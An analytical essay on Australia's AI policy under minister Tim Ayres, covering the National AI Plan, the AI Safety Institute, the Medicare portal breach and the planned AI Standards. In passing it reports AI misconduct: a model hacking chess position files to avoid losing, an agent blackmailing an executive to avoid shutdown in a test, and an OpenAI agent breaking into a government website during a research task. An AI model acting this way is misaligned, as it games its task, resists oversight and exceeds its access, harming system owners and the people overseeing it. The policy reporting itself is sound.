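Ayres made his fullest argument for the plan at the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. The Lowy Institute's *Senator Tim Ayres on the Australian Government's National AI Plan* dates the event to 3 December, but he said in the speech that he was releasing the plan "today", which would date the speech to 2 December.

Ayres began his *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute* with manufacturing, which he said had fallen from 14.8 per cent of the economy in 1990 to 5.9 per cent by 2020. He said Australia now ranked 105th in the world for the complexity of its exports, behind Botswana. The country had lost skills and research along with its factories. As in earlier speeches, he linked this to declining faith in democracy and to pandemic shortages. He said he approached AI the same way as these industrial problems.

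From there he argued that Australia could not stay out of AI. Refusing it would be "impractical, maybe impossible" and "intergenerational robbery", because future Australians would lose what the technology could do for medicine, housing and energy. But he said that taking whatever the United States and China produced would repeat the mistake Australia had made with manufacturing. AI therefore had to strengthen the country's autonomy, which meant building data centres and AI companies at home. His argument is weakest where it moves from data centres to autonomy. An American-owned data centre in Sydney running an American model would bring investment and some control over data, but Australia would still depend on a foreign supplier for the technology.

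He then explained why there would be no single AI Act. The technology was changing daily, so a "set and forget" law might not keep anyone safe. Existing laws already applied. A catch-all act could duplicate them and blur the responsibilities of the regulators who enforced them. The last point has some merit, and some lawyers and engineers agreed with him. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), the legal scholar Niloufer Selvadurai said that building on existing law helped to avoid gaps and overlaps, and the engineer Javaan Chahl thought it almost impossible to define AI for a court without including ordinary software.

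However, Ayres was arguing against only one version of Husic's proposal. The 2024 paper also included an option to write the guardrails into existing laws one sector at a time, which would have met Ayres's objection about duplication. Some of the guardrails also don't date quickly, because duties such as testing a model before release or keeping records that outsiders can check make sense whatever the model can do.

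Ayres said very little in the speech about the gravest risks. He said that AI, like any new technology, brought new risks and "undesired consequences". The harms he named were fake pornography, stalking tools and a widening gap between those who use AI well and those who don't. He did not mention AI that could help someone build a biological weapon, or the loss of human control over an advanced system. Experts surveyed for a report that September had given top priority to models that provide "access to dangerous capabilities", such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*.

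The plan goes slightly further than the speech. It refers to a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology, and it includes "upstream" risks in the institute's remit, which come from a model's capabilities and the way developers build and train it. It also mentions artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across all mental work, once, as a "future prospect" for national security agencies to discuss with their partners. Officials evidently knew of these concerns, so Ayres probably chose to leave them out of a speech meant to build confidence in AI.

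### Critics and supporters

Many researchers thought the government relied too heavily on laws that predate the technology. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, pointed to AI agents, which can move money or make bookings without checking with the user. In the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025), she compared the plan to regulating drones "with road rules". Her colleague Armin Chitizadeh objected to a habit of building first and fixing later, because engineers may be unable to make a complex AI system safe once it exists.

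Ayres could answer that the law still applies when an AI agent misuses someone's money, but it is difficult to prove who is responsible. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argued in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that AI systems are too complex and autonomous for existing rules to assign liability easily, and that Australian courts had heard almost no test cases. They also noted that the government had scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts. Greg Sadler, the spokesman for Australians for AI Safety, had argued in September that a business that buys an AI model cannot see inside it, so holding the business responsible for the model's flaws is like asking drivers to install their own airbags. Sadler nevertheless welcomed the institute, which his group had campaigned for.

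A Lowy Institute article published after the speech called the reliance on older laws a "structural gamble", because Ayres had not explained who would handle a risk that involved privacy, employment and national security at once. His answer to such criticism was the AI Safety Institute, which would look across the whole of government. The institute could help find gaps in the law, but parliament would still have to legislate to fill them.

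The Greens' David Shoebridge called the institute a "toothless tiger" and accused Labor of "choosing corporate profits over community rights", as reported in Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*. Simon Kriss, who runs Sovereign Australia AI, supported light regulation but used the same phrase because he worried the institute could do little about models that Australians buy from overseas. Digital Rights Watch, a civil society group, said in its *Media Release* (2025) that the plan "folds to Big Tech", but it liked the plan's ambitions on privacy and workers' participation.

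Shoebridge had also said that algorithms were driving extremism. When reporters put this to Ayres at the launch, he said the institute would work with police, intelligence agencies and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. Asked what would have to happen before the government stepped in, he said it would "not hesitate to crack down hard when it's required". Reporters asked again whether he had any examples in mind, and he said he was confident that the institute would do its work. If the government's case for waiting is that it can respond quickly, it needs some idea of what would prompt it to act, and Ayres didn't offer one.

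Husic kept calling for an AI Act through November, and the Coalition cited this as a sign of disarray. Its industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, accused Labor of "dithering" and warned that AI could become a "trojan horse" for union interference. Hawke's *Joint Media Release* described the plan as an early Christmas present for the unions but approved of the decision not to create an AI Act. The plan promised unions consultation but gave them no new legal rights. In the Lowy speech, Ayres defended the unions' role. He recalled that the Financial Review had run an opinion piece headed "Tim Ayres is wrong" the morning after his June address, and that his son, who had not been a reader of the paper, had it open at home that evening. Ayres said there was "no world" in which unions were not a valued partner in adopting AI.

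The unions were mostly supportive. The ACTU's assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, said that AI companies had stolen "too many livelihoods" and called the institute an important first step towards making them obey Australian law. The Finance Sector Union was less comfortable. When reporters told Ayres that workers in its survey were worried about AI arriving without guardrails, he answered that Australians were sceptical of AI but also quick to use it, and that bad experiences with social media had shaped their views. He added that he had seen factory workers adapt to robots and automation, but he did not offer the finance workers any new protection.

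Technology companies had fewer complaints. Microsoft supported the institute, and DIGI, an association whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, welcomed the plan for making the government's approach clear. Earlier in the year, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had favoured using existing laws and asked for the guardrails to be paused, according to *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan*. Its advice gave ministers an economic argument for their approach, although Bello y Villarino and Fraser considered the commission's view poorly supported.

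Other critics shared Ayres's enthusiasm for AI but wanted more investment. Sue Keay, who directs the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) that the plan listed everything the government should be doing without committing real investment. She was particularly frustrated that the government was only starting to assess how much computing power Australian researchers had, years after other countries had begun building more. Ayres had told the Lowy audience that the government was "doing its part" with its $460 million, but that money was already in place, so Keay's argument was stronger.

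## The move to mandatory AI standards, 2026

Ayres renounced Canadian citizenship on 29 December 2025. A new law had made him a Canadian on 15 December because he has a Canadian-born grandfather. The law, *An Act to amend the Citizenship Act (2025)* (openparliament.ca, 2025), gave citizenship by descent to people born abroad to a citizen parent, and gave some of them a simpler way to renounce it. Section 44 of the Australian constitution bars foreign citizens from standing for parliament or sitting in it. Ayres could keep his seat because he was not a Canadian when voters elected him, had not sought the citizenship and had renounced it.

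### The AI Safety Institute at work

The AI Safety Institute started early in 2026 under Kate Conroy. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney around the middle of the year, Charlton said the institute's team included people from the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May, Australia signed agreements with Britain and Canada to share testing methods and information about risks. This supplied some of the expertise researchers had asked for.

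It also had two research projects. In the first, it worked with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, to study what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and the road still jams. A false or malicious instruction could also spread from agent to agent without any one company seeing the whole chain. CSIRO led the second project, on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers were looking for ways for humans to oversee and verify very capable systems.

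When they announced the institute, Ayres and Charlton had spoken only of people misusing AI, but Charlton now ranked misalignment above all other frontier risks. He described a model that was losing to a strong chess program and hacked the files that recorded the pieces' positions. In another test, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and it resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton stressed that researchers had engineered the blackmail scenario, and said the time to act was while such behaviour was still confined to the laboratory. But an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that June, and the government did not find out until September.

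"We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification," Charlton said. But an aviation regulator can ground a plane, and he said in the same speech that the institute was not a regulator. He preferred that the agencies that already understood each sector apply existing laws, with new powers where they needed them. He had made a similar case in May, saying there was no single AI regulator because the technology would be in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

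Ayres told the ABC's *Four Corners* programme in June that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an act developed in 2026 would be adequate. ABC News (2026) reported that he believed existing legislation gave enough protection when properly enforced.

### The Office of AI

In a speech on 15 July, Albanese said the government would legislate a set of Australian standards for AI, and he established an Office of AI in his own department the same day. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, gave most of its detail on large data centres. Their owners would be legally required to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their consumption when the grid needed it and use as little water as possible. Albanese planned to take the proposal to state and territory leaders in August and to legislate early in 2027.

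Ayres had done much of the groundwork for this. In March he and Charlton had released a set of Data Centre Expectations on energy, water and community benefit, and large technology companies had signed memorandums of understanding with the government. The law firm Clayton Utz noted in *From Principles to Power Points* that the expectations were not binding. The July plan would turn them into law, and the Office of AI would coordinate the work across government alongside Ayres and Charlton.

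Ayres described the announcement much more narrowly than some lawyers did. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called it a reversal and took it to mean that ministers had concluded AI needed purpose-built rules. Lander & Rogers also saw AI-specific regulation back on the agenda but found little detail. When Patricia Karvelas asked Ayres that afternoon whether Husic had been right about guardrails, he answered that Albanese had announced "Australian standards, for large data centres" (*Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*). She asked three more times whether the law would go further, and he kept returning to data centres and the training of AI models inside them. Capital Brief reported that Albanese had also said he was not trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk".

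The evidence from July suggests that White & Case had read too much into the speech. A rule about who pays for a power line is a planning rule and would not address models that deceive their users. Ayres presented the law as the next stage of a "steady workmanlike process" that began with the National AI Plan. He also repeated the argument from his Lowy address that Australia should help build AI and not just buy it.

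The next morning, in *Interview on the Today Show*, the hosts asked Ayres why the government had taken so long and how Australia could be leading the world when Britain had set up an Office for AI in 2018. He replied that Australia's framework would be mandatory. He also said that data centres would create more electricity than they used, which goes further than the official promise that they would underwrite their own supply. The opposition had called the new office another layer of bureaucracy. Ayres dismissed this as "juvenile" and said that AI touched every part of government, so somebody had to coordinate the response.

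He was more persuasive about where the data centres should go. He had just visited Muswellbrook in the Upper Hunter, a coal and power station district, where he said councils wanted data centres for the generation, battery storage and industrial jobs that would come with them. Karvelas told him that Queensland's government was worried about electricity prices and would not simply sign up, and asked whether communities could veto a project. Ayres said only that the centres had to be in "the right place".

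Copyright was harder to settle. The July announcement promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted a deal on copyright and was considering an investment in Australia that Karvelas put at US$15 billion. The following week, in *Interview on Sky AM Agenda with Laura Jayes*, Jayes said that rights holders wanted to negotiate for themselves, while Anthropic feared that individual deals would set a worldwide precedent. When she called this a stalemate, Ayres replied that it was one only "if there's not leadership from government". He said that copyright protections would not change and that the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, was leading the talks, but he would not promise a result by the end of the year. With the law unchanged, the government could bring the two sides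 together but had little means of making either settle.

### The consumer safety priorities

The July announcement had left everyday harms for later. The government published its plans for those in the same month, and Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, assigned each to a minister:

- Anika Wells, the communications minister, would legislate a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to build in safety and deal with likely harms in advance.
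- Rowland would consult on a second round of privacy reform and write a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.
- Amanda Rishworth, the workplace minister, would take up AI safety at work in a forum of government, employers and unions.
- Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, would examine consumer law on surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses personal data to charge customers different prices, and on purchases that AI agents make.

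Ayres put his name to the list but led none of its items. In his *Interview on ABC Radio National Breakfast with Sally Sara*, he said that public discussion had not highlighted these five areas before. That was not true of privacy, because the National AI Plan had already promised to overhaul the Privacy Act.

Sara asked him about Robodebt, the previous government's automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Ayres blamed the "callous disregard" of Scott Morrison and other ministers more than the software, and promised that there would always be a responsible person in the chain of decisions. That person offers little protection if, as in Ayres's account of Robodebt, the people in charge do not care whom they hurt. Someone with a false debt also needs a way to challenge it, which was one of the guardrails Husic had proposed in 2024.

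Ayres had little new to say about work, the subject closest to his own history. The unions wanted a bigger say in how employers introduced AI, and Jayes said they were asking for a veto where jobs were at stake. Ayres told several interviewers that Rishworth was working through the issues with business and unions. He repeated to Jayes that factory workers had accepted robots and automation. He also said that some business leaders who had never dealt with a union were now phoning unions for advice. Jayes pointed out that many businesses have no unionised workforce.

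### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal AI agent at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) says the site held aggregate figures about health spending. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

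The harm was therefore small, but the agent broke into a government system to complete an ordinary research task, without anyone misusing it. Charlton had described this kind of failure in his speech, but Ayres had left it out of his.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia kept for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email, according to almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament in late November. The institute is in Ayres's department, so the department knew by about 19 September. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce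 the breach before they were ready to.

Albanese said on 24 September that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The government was not quick either, since Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Richard Marles, who had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month as acting prime minister, said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

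OpenAI took 54 days to record what its agent had done and another 29 to tell Australia. A duty to report incidents would have shortened the second delay, but shortening the first would have required better monitoring inside the company.

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review of how it handled AI cyber breaches. In the same month it issued a consultation paper on the planned law. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) noted that the consultation paper covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and proposed safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier AI. Those conditions went beyond the energy and water rules that Ayres had emphasised in July. But a rule for training in Australia would not obviously apply to an agent that an American company was running elsewhere.

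### The November appointment

On 6 November Ayres was appointed to administer the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet in addition to his own department. The most likely reason is that it housed the Office of AI and was preparing the standards, and the appointment gave him formal authority there. The appointment did not raise his rank.

The public knows about this kind of appointment because of Morrison, who secretly acquired powers over five extra departments in 2020 and 2021, including the industry department. Most of the ministers already running them did not know. Virginia Bell, a former High Court judge, investigated in 2022 and recommended that the government publish all such appointments. Parliament then made publication a legal requirement. The notice of Ayres's appointment was a routine disclosure under that law.

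### The AI Standards

Albanese announced on 10 November that the law would cover the companies that make frontier AI as well as data centres. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the AI Standards would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Each would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of its models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
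- notify the government rapidly of incidents

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose significant penalties. The government also released the rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Accepting these recommendations did not commit the government to either measure.

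Compulsory evaluation would fix the AI Safety Institute's main weakness, which was that it could examine a model only if the company agreed. Marles defended the requirement in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), saying that AI needed "greater risk management" and that independent assessment was important. Albanese said that public acceptance was "absolutely critical" if Australia was to benefit from AI. The government was also trying to attract the companies it planned to regulate. OpenAI, for example, was involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney.

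The AI Standards are stricter than Husic's guardrails for a few companies but apply much more narrowly. The 2024 proposal would have bound anyone who developed or deployed AI in a high-risk setting, as well as the makers of all general-purpose models. If an employer bought software to screen job applicants, for example, both the employer and the supplier would have had to test the system, allow human oversight and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. The AI Standards, as Albanese described them, would place no duty on the employer, and none on the supplier unless it was a frontier AI company. However, the 2024 paper had not settled who would enforce its guardrails, and none of the ten required anyone to tell the government about a dangerous incident.

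The applicant would have to rely on the measures that other ministers were preparing. One, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, would require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that significantly affect people. Applicants would learn that software is involved, but the measure would give them no way to contest the decision.

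Neely, who advises company boards, objected to this patchwork because each obligation has its own timetable and looks narrow, so a board can easily underestimate how much the law will require of it. Charlton had already answered a similar criticism in his Sydney speech, arguing that working through existing regulators meant "faster rules", made by people who knew their sectors. Speed is a fair argument for changing consumer or privacy law, but it was less convincing for frontier models because no existing regulator was responsible for inspecting them. The government conceded this when it proposed a new regulator.

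In the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the unions welcomed both the mandatory protections and a dedicated body to enforce them. Their demand for more say over AI at work remained with Rishworth's forum.

By early December none of this was law. The government intended to legislate early in 2027, and parliament would have to decide which models would count as frontier AI, how large the penalties should be and how much power the regulator would have over companies based overseas.

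### Who drove the change

Albanese appears to have done the most to bring about the move to mandatory standards. He gave the July speech, put the Office of AI in his own department and announced the regulator. In *Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke*, Ayres attributed the change from guidelines to mandatory rules to "a body of work" within the cabinet, which is probably true but does not show who argued for what.

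Ayres's contribution is clearest on data centres. He and Charlton wrote the expectations that became the first part of the law, and got companies to sign up to those expectations before Albanese made them compulsory. On frontier AI, Ayres seems to have followed rather than led. In June he doubted that a new act would help, and in July he told Karvelas that the law was about data centres. Charlton understood the danger of misaligned AI well enough to explain it in public, but he too was still defending an approach without an AI regulator.

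Albanese had promised legislation two months before he learned of the Medicare incident, but the incident gave him a strong reason to widen the law from data centres to the companies themselves. Ayres could say that he had always allowed for more regulation if events required it, as the National AI Plan did. But he had also argued that existing laws were enough if regulators enforced them, an argument the government no longer relied on for frontier AI after September.
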